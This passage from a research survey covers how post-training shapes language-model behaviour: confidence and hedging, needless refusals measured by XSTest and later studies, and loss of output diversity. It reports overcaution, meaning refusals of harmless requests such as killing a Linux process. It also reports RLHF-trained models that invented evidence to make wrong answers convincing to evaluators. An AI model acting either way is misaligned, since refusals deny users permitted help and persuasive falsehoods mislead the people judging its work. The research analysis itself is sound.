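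The human judgments behind that reward model showed a far weaker bias. People chose uncertain answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones, and they slightly preferred plain answers to confident ones. A 9% difference corresponds to a reward gap of at most about 0.2, whereas the reward model's gap was 5.9. The artificial test may explain some of this contrast, since a hedge adds little to an answer about a capital city. But the pattern resembles the one for length, where reward models exaggerated a slight human preference.

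Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different training stages in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Models without RLHF used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, and the RLHF models did the reverse. They counted text-davinci-002 as the supervised fine-tuned GPT-3 model, although human ratings had already influenced it.

In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, about 90% of the time. This was nearly as often as they relied on explicitly confident ones. Preference training that removes hedges may therefore mislead users into treating answers as confident, even if it adds no phrases such as "I'm certain".

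### Wrong answers that convince people

Judges can also reward an answer for being persuasive, even if it contains no confident phrases. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness.

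On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the story task, from 47% to 70% with a general reward model, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. A model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

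The setup made this result more likely. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The language model was given only a shortened version, and in about 86 to 88% of cases that version lacked the information needed to answer. So the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward little besides plausibility.

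Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, so whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes would fool people is unknown. The large difference between full and shortened text suggests that accuracy depended heavily on what the reward model could check.

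### Tests that reward guessing

Overconfidence can also arise when no judge favours confident answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

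They propose stating a confidence threshold c in each question and charging c/(1 − c) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if

p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − c) > 0,

which simplifies to p > c. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and the 10% guess loses eight points on average.

The argument shows that developers who optimize for these benchmarks have an incentive to train models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence came from that incentive. Verifiable-reward training creates the same incentive directly if it rewards only correct answers, so a model can become overconfident without strong preference training.

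A different reward can reverse the effect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewarded justified confidence and penalized confident mistakes. Afterwards, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its accuracy didn't fall. Such training doesn't always work this well. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models' average stated confidence after reinforcement learning was only 9.7% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, while their accuracy was 39.1% lower.

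### Why a count of hedges doesn't measure optimization

Suppose a reference model hedges on half of its medical answers and half of its trivia answers. Hedged answers score one point higher than unhedged ones on medicine and one point lower on trivia. At a tilt strength of 1, the ideal trained model hedges on 73% of medical answers and 27% of trivia answers. At a tilt strength of 3, the rates are 95% and 5%. In a test with equal numbers of medical and trivia questions, the overall hedging rate is 50% at every tilt strength.

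Splitting the test by topic would reveal the change in this example, but not its cause. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning could produce the same split, and so could rubrics that reward disclaimers on medical questions. Some hedges soften agreement with a user's mistake, which makes them a form of sycophancy.

Even models from the same family can differ in whether they hedge or sound confident. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine deployed chat models to express their certainty, six used significantly more confident phrases than uncertain ones. The smallest Llama 2 chat model used more uncertain phrases, unlike the larger Llama 2 chat models. A high count of hedges could result from strong training towards caution or weak training towards assurance, and an outsider could not tell which without knowing what the reward favoured.

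## Needless refusals

In 2023 a user asked Meta's Llama 2 how to kill a Linux process ("kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a running program). The model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". It suggested reading about process management instead, and listed the "kill" command among the tools for it. Later that year Anthropic's Claude 2.1 apologized and declined to explain how to stop all the Python processes on a server. Lambert quotes both answers as examples of the behaviour that led people to accuse models, especially Llama 2, of "too much RLHF".

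Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method. RLHF was central to teaching these models to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and usefulness. Deployment settings such as the system prompt also affected the answers. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he gives no measurements, but several experiments are relevant to it.

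### Measuring needless refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the standard test for needless refusals, has 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" The questions cover ten types, with 25 of each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts made by changing a few words, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

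The researchers read every response and classified it as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal. A partial refusal might call killing time at an airport unsafe but then suggest ways to pass the time there.

| Model | Safe questions, fully refused | Safe questions, partly refused | Unsafe questions, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
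| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt eliminated nearly two-thirds of its full refusals of safe questions, with no change to the model's parameters. Meta dropped the prompt after criticism, including an early version of this study. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral's model caused needless refusals, which it had almost never made before. Both results support Lambert's point about deployment settings.

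Training may still be partly responsible, because even without the system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused one safe question in seven, and it wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers. GPT-4 refused unsafe questions just as often as Llama 2 and safe ones less than half as often, so a model can be as safe as Llama 2 with fewer needless refusals. Nearly all of GPT-4's needless refusals concerned private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might accept some needless refusals there to keep the model strict about privacy.

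XSTest is better at exposing needless refusals than at ruling them out, because it consists of short English questions asked one at a time, and small changes in wording sometimes reversed a model's decision. Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases also introduces errors. One program that did this classified GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began by saying sorry about the hamster.

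### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Röttger and colleagues attribute the failures to "lexical overfitting". If "kill" appears in the safety data almost only in harmful requests, a model can learn to refuse requests that contain the word, even when their intention is harmless. They couldn't check this for Llama 2 because Meta had not published its training data. Researchers have since trained models themselves to see how it happens.

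Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three base models using supervised fine-tuning and no preference training. The data were 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest refused 75%. But the refusal rate on harmless requests that looked harmful also exceeded 20%.

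Their explanation starts from what one training step does. Training a model to refuse request x adjusts its parameters, and the same adjustment alters its answers to every other request x′. To a first approximation,

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ similarity of x and x′,

where the similarity measures how strongly the two requests depend on the same parameters. The researchers estimated it from the model's gradients for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The harmful requests and their lookalikes were highly similar, and stayed so throughout training. Each lesson in refusing a harmful request was therefore also a lesson in refusing its lookalikes.

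The smallest model also became somewhat more likely to refuse ordinary prompts. In the early and middle phases of training, its probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%. That figure is for this one prompt, not the refusal rate across ordinary prompts.

Ordinary wording can cue a needless refusal, as can an alarming word like "kill". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the harm from harmful training requests. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. The researchers call what remains a refusal trigger. A Llama 3 model previously tuned not to refuse rejected 4% of these triggers. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it rejected all of them, as well as 96% of versions rewritten to drop many of the original details.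 When harmless examples carried most of the weight in training, it rejected 71% of the triggers and 45% of the rewritten versions.

The researchers also compared activations inside a Llama 2 model after similar training. For each harmless test prompt, they found the most similar triggers and averaged their similarity to the prompt. Prompts that the model rejected were more similar to the triggers than prompts it answered. This is a correlation, but the behaviour on rewritten triggers also suggests that similarity to the triggers leads to refusals.

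If refusals spread through shared features, then training on harmless examples with those features should limit the spread. To test this, Xue and colleagues mixed the refusals with either about 22,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca or 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. They used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a rule checked whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the Llama 3 model refused and, in the last column, the share of harmful prompts that it didn't refuse.

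| Training | School maths | General chat prompts | Hard lookalikes | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 17% | 86% |
| Supervised, general examples | 96% | 57% | 100% | 1% |
| Supervised, matched examples | 1% | 21% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 0% | 7% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 0% | 4% | 57% | 25% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more needless refusals than the 22,000 general ones, but they also reduced safety somewhat. Reinforcement learning, which critics usually blame, spread refusal to ordinary prompts much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The extreme figures are somewhat uncertain because a program counted refusals by their stock phrases. Lu and colleagues also mixed in general examples from Alpaca, but they reported no refusal rate near 96% on ordinary prompts. The difference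 may be due to how heavily each team weighted the refusals.

### Training on reasons instead of refusals

The wording of the refusals also matters. A typical safety example opens with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested these parts separately and together. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with the harmful requests answered by the stock sentence, the reason or both. They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 harmful requests. These are the shares of XSTest's safe questions that Llama 3.1 8B refused, under a strict judge that also counts partial refusals.

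| Harmful requests in training | Stock sentence only | Sentence and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

Training on reasons alone gave the fewest needless refusals at every size, in all four models and on a second set of lookalikes. With stock sentences, using eight times as much safety data raised needless refusals from 52% to 84%. With reasons, the extra data made almost no difference in this model, though it raised the rate by 8 to 11 points in two of the others. The reason-only models usually refused harmful requests about as reliably as their counterparts. The largest exception was a Mistral model that complied with 12% of the requests in one harmful set, compared with 2 to 3% for its counterparts.

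A stock refusal can be given to any request, unlike a refusal with a reason specific to the request. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "steal", Mistral answered 40% of harmless questions containing it, down from 68%. These figures are rough because there were only 50 questions per word, and the effect was small for some words.

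A stock sentence can increase needless refusals even when it doesn't refuse anything. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama's needless refusals rose from 29% to 56%. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the resulting model thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. Any fixed opening seems to make it easier for the model to fall into its usual warnings.

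### Changing what the reward asks for

Lu's and Kim's fine-tuning experiments used only supervised training. OpenAI ran a comparison that bears on the reinforcement learning stage. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. One version learned to decide whether to comply or refuse. The other learned "safe completion", for which the reward is

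reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer that seriously breaks the safety policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but may score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, and earn 0.6. (These scores are illustrative.) An informative refusal that offers alternatives can also count as helpful.

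The researchers tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Among safe answers, the safe-completion version's were slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, largely because it replaced flat refusals with cautions and alternatives. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's.

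Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows that developers can make a model noticeably less dismissive without reducing the amount of safety training. It can't show how many needless refusals disappeared, because they didn't report a refusal rate and the largest gain came where a refusal was justified.

### Refusals before any assistant training

Language models refuse some requests even before they are trained as assistants. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests each. The models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests, but these were ordinary instructions, so the result is little evidence of how often either kind refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

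Two of the base models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, came out after ChatGPT and may have learned to refuse from training text that their developers had filtered or that other models had written. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences unlike its chat version's lectures. Pythia, an older open model with well-documented training data, refused 13% when one of the researchers tested it later. In Gemma and Qwen, removing a single direction from the base model's internal activations nearly eliminated refusals, as it does in their chat versions, so later training apparently strengthened a mechanism those two models already had.

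Base models can also refuse safe questions that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim gave the base version of Llama 3.1, with no fine-tuning, a prompt containing five example conversations, some of which dealt with harmful requests. The model refused 48% of XSTest's safe questions when the examples answered harmful requests with a stock refusal and a reason, and 19% when they gave only a reason.

### Refusals in 2026

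The kind of needless refusal seen in 2023 has become rare. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six current models on ten public test sets and found the older tests of needless refusal close to saturated. On a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%, and a separate filter blocked another 17.4% before the model could answer.

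Filters can make the same model seem both permissive and obstructive. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless prompts in tests of its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester found that an older model, Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of tasks. Anthropic describes this caution as deliberate. It gave the filters for the later Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because that model was better at hacking, and said they would still block some harmless uses.

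Current models can differ widely in how often they refuse biology prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses 47 sets of three research prompts with the same framing, one benign, one borderline and one open to misuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, while models from three other developers refused almost nothing in the whole test.

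A single model's refusal rate depends heavily on the task. *GlobeBench* (2026) had 20 models simulate environments in text, and Opus 5 refused 64% of the items. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which asked models to choose between gambles and sure outcomes, Opus 5 refused nothing. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused one task about its own autonomy on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. The researchers couldn't find out why, because the safety filter returns no reason for a refusal.

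### What a refusal rate can reveal

The kinds of prompts a model refuses are more informative than how often it refuses. If it refuses prompts containing a word such as "kill" across unrelated subjects, the safety data probably contained too few harmless uses of that word. If it refuses a whole subject however the user phrases the question, the cause is more likely to be a policy or a filter. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found much higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in models from elsewhere, and they attribute the difference to government censorship. A developer can also accept more needless refusals in return for safety. When Anthropic tested its coding assistant on cybersecurity tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

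The strength of preference training is harder to judge from refusals, because stronger training can raise or lower the refusal rate. Suppose a reference model refuses 20% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the reward model scores those refusals one point above proper answers, a tilt strength of 3 raises the rate to 83%, as in the earlier example. If it scores them one point below, the same tilt lowers the rate to 1%. A model that almost never refuses harmless requests may therefore have had stronger preference training than one that often does.

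Kim and Kim's results include refusal rates on XSTest's safe questions for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version, which had no preference training and was fine-tuned on 256 harmful requests paired with standard refusals, refused 61% of the questions. Meta's chat version, which had preference training, refused 15%.

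## Loss of diversity

If a user asks a chat assistant for a joke about coffee five times, it may tell the same joke each time. Researchers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse. None of the answers is faulty on its own, so a tester can see the problem only by sampling many answers to one prompt.

The evidence that preference training reduces diversity has been mixed from early on. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found RLHF made a model's summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of its responses to instructions. Critics also blamed RLHF for the sameness of text-davinci-002's outputs, though that model was not trained with reinforcement learning (covered later).

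### Four measures of variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four measures. Suppose a model answers a prompt four times, and three of the answers are the same joke in different words.

Variety of wording is the number of distinct words and short phrases across all four answers, adjusted for their total length. It could be high here because each retelling uses new words.

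To measure variety of meaning, the tester uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then averages the distance (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs. Suppose a model asked four times for a joke tells the same joke three times in different words and a different joke once. If the three retellings get identical vectors and the other joke gets a vector orthogonal to them, three of the six pairs are at distance 0 and three are at distance 1, so the average is 0.5.

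The Vendi score expresses the same similarities as an effective number of different answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by the number of answers. In the example they are 3/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.75. Two tellings of each joke would give exactly 2. The score isn't a count of ideas, though. Sixteen answers that all differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair, score about 1.9.

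Finally, a classifier can judge whether answers imply or contradict each other. The resulting score for logical variety is near 0 if the answers all imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they tend to contradict each other.

### Why preference training should narrow answers

The tilting formula moves probability towards high-reward answers, which concentrates most of it on fewer answers. Suppose the reference model has very many equally likely answers whose rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Two samples from the ideal tilt are then exp(t²s²) times as likely to be the same answer as they are under the reference model. With s = 1, that factor is 2.7 at t = 1 and 55 at t = 2, where K is only 2 nats.

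Ideal preference training keeps answers with equal rewards in their original proportions to one another, however strongly it favours high-reward answers. If all of a model's jokes about coffee earned the same reward, its choice among them would stay as varied as before.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges break such ties in favour of familiar text. They call this typicality bias and model it as

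reward = usefulness + α × log π₀(y|x),

where π₀ is the base model's probability, used as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this into the tilting formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + αt) × exp(t × usefulness).

Training therefore raises the old probabilities of equally useful answers to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. If a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α is 0.5, the shares become 58%, 27% and 15% at t = 1. At t = 10, the most common joke's share reaches 95%.

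The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so for no good reason, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The estimates can't be used directly in the formula above because the researchers fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

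### Why a common answer can crowd out an equally good one

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cause that doesn't depend on judges at all. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among answers and follows the gradient of its average reward. For any two answers i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

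where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Because p multiplies a, a common good answer gains faster than a rare one that is equally good.

Suppose good answers A and B start at 30% and 10%, and a bad answer starts at 60%. By the time training has cut the bad answer to 1%, A is at about 95% and B at about 4%. The ideal tilt would have kept A three times as common as B, because it includes a penalty on K that this learner lacks.

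Such a collapse needs at least one worse answer to start. If every answer earns the same reward, every a is zero and the equation predicts no change, so the paper slightly overstates the case when it calls the collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. Its remedy is to divide each reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch of samples. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version found all four.

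This mechanism applies to any reward, including an automatic check of correctness. Sameness could therefore come from RLVR as easily as from preference training.

### Three routes through OLMo 3

Karouzos and colleagues used OLMo 3's published checkpoints to look for the training stage at which the model's answers lost their variety. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

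The versions belong to three lines: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. For the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's examples gave answers without the reasoning and came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line was trained with RLVR directly from the base model. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

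| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came before preference training, so DPO had little variety left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the earlier loss to the narrow range of examples, since a model that imitates two similar teachers learns to answer as they do.

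The Instruct line is harder to interpret because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. At that checkpoint, variety had already fallen to 38% of the base level. The broader examples in the Instruct SFT raised it to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. The two lines may therefore have ended at similar levels partly because they share early training.

DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety in the Instruct line but only about a tenth in the Think line, so how much variety each line had before DPO doesn't explain the whole difference. The preference data also differed, because the Instruct line's included extra pairs judged by a GPT model and pairs from longer conversations. Some of DPO's effect may also have come from imitating the Qwen model that wrote many of the preferred answers.

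The averages combine tasks with very different results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Instruct line lost 8% of the base model's variety during SFT and 48% during DPO, while the Think line lost 66% during SFT and 13% during DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites another study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, until 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing. The Think line contradicts that pattern, even though the Instruct line from the same model family fits it.

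The RL-Zero models were trained without a penalty on K and kept 93% of the base model's variety. The theory that reinforcement learning inevitably causes collapse may still describe where a long enough run would end, but these runs stopped well short of that. The models were also much weaker at school maths, solving 50 to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

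### Varied wording and uniform meaning

After post-training, OLMo 3's Think line wrote stories that varied more in wording but less in meaning. On story prompts, its variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A tester who counted only different words could conclude that the model had become more creative.

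Part of the rise in wording diversity may be due to the base model repeating itself within a story. The measure pools the text of all 16 answers, so this repetition lowers the base model's score even if its stories differ from one another.

The finished model's stories could be similar in meaning without having the same plot, because an embedding can place two stories close together when they share a theme or tone. Their logical variety was 1.12, only slightly below the base model's 1.16, so they still described incompatible events. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Someone who wanted one story would probably choose the finished model, but someone who wanted twenty different ones might not.

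### How much of the loss was wrong answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a base model gives five different answers to a sum and four are wrong, training that removes the wrong ones makes the model more useful.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and among only the correct ones, to separate the loss that comes from removing wrong answers from the loss among correct answers. On school maths problems, the base model scored 0.172 for all answers and 0.135 for correct ones, while the finished Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Variety fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones, so about 70% of the loss remained when wrong answers were excluded.

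The paper's summary figures for the share of the loss that persists among correct answers are:

- 83% on following precise instructions
- 57 to 64% on maths
- 38% on MBPP, a set of programming tasks
- less than 10% on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks

These shares are rough. The paper's table gives about 65% on MBPP for the finished Think model alone, well above the summary figure. The HumanEval result is also based on few correct answers from the base model, because it solved only 1.6% of the problems at the first attempt.

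Repeated sampling helps little once a model's answers lose diversity, because majority voting corrects errors only if they differ between samples. On school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. On TruthfulQA, majority voting lowered most models' accuracy, because their most common answer was often the misconception.

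Stories and contested questions have no correct answer, so responses to them can't be filtered for correctness. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think line lost 78% of its variety of meaning, but the measures can't show whether it lost bad answers or legitimate points of view.

### Chat templates and prompts

The variety of a model's output depends on the format of its prompt, even when its parameters stay the same. Assistants normally receive messages inside a chat template, which adds markers for the user's and assistant's turns. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared this template with the bare instruction on five models and nine tasks. The template reduced variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When the researchers used the template to ask one model for random news, nearly all of its 1,024 headlines were about science. With the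 bare instruction, the model also wrote headlines about sport, health and politics.

One of the five models, the SFT version of Tülu 3, had no preference training. When completing a set of short stories, it scored 0.39 for variety of meaning with the template and 0.56 without it. Llama 3's chat version scored 0.19 and 0.38. The template can therefore reduce variety even without preference training. Llama's lower scores are consistent with preference training also narrowing answers, but the two models differ in many other ways.

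Using meaningless markers or plain speaker labels instead helped only modestly. Yun and colleagues suggest that any dialogue-like structure triggers behaviour learned in instruction tuning. Users of a commercial chat service generally can't remove the template, so their samples include its effect.

Changing the prompt can restore some of the lost diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. The paper estimates that this recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers together. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The gap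 between the two kinds of list was wider for poems and stories, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as a plain list, or worse.

These results cast doubt on the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes made when a model is used can't restore lost diversity. They tested only one such change, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. They write that it didn't restore variety on any task, yet their table shows that the finished model's variety on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating human-written ones 13% of the time instead of 38%, so the extra variety may have been mostly errors. Their evidence shows that this change is a poor remedy, but it provides little information about whether prompts that ask for variety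 would work.

### Sameness across companies

Different companies' models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

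However, high similarity scores need a baseline, because any two answers to the same question have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas. For example, if a prompt asked for a metaphor about time, one answer might compare it to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness was real, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

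It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the answers they examined from the original study compared time to a river, but this is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

This resemblance could come from similar preference training at every company, shared training data, or imitation. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. *Character-Name Concentration* cites research that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on Gwern.net, attributes the sameness of other models to preference training but adds that even models without RLHF can acquire it by imitating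 ChatGPT's text.

### From narrow answers to their cause

The two finished OLMo 3 models kept similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%, but DPO removed 4% of the base model's variety in one line and 23% in the other. The Think model was already as narrow after SFT alone as it would be at the end. A tester who measured only the finished models might reasonably but wrongly guess that they had lost similar amounts of variety to preference training.

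A model with varied answers could also have had strong preference training, because later fine-tuning can restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four finished chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. They measured how often two of a model's answers matched, relative to how often two people's answers did. Three of the four models started at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate, and with enough examples all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some of the models' solutions were initially more varied than human ones, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the examples.

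Sampling temperature is a smaller complication, because lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the OLMo 3 base model's variety of meaning by 11%, compared with the 62% that the Think line lost during SFT.

If a model's answers to open-ended prompts are much less varied than its base version's, with the same template and temperature, some stage of post-training probably narrowed them. In OLMo 3, RLVR on its own barely changed variety on story prompts, so a large loss on such prompts suggests that supervised fine-tuning or preference training was responsible. Attributing the loss to preference training requires the checkpoint from just before that stage, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

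## Three guesses about causes that were later checked

Outsiders can rarely check a guess about how a commercial model acquired a habit, because developers publish little about training. OpenAI has published enough to check such guesses at least partly for three habits of its own models: repetitive answers in 2022, flattery in 2025 and frequent mentions of goblins in 2026.

### Repetitive answers from text-davinci-002

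In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus reported in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 varied little. Each time Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model gave much the same reply, that there was no one answer. When choosing the next token, it often assigned one token a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. OpenAI's older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers, with a slight preference for 42.

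A low sampling temperature would not explain this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers became nonsense before they became usefully varied. When Janus rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue from there, the model often returned to almost the same closing sentence. Some prompts avoided the problem. When the prompt imitated a Python session, the model's random numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's.

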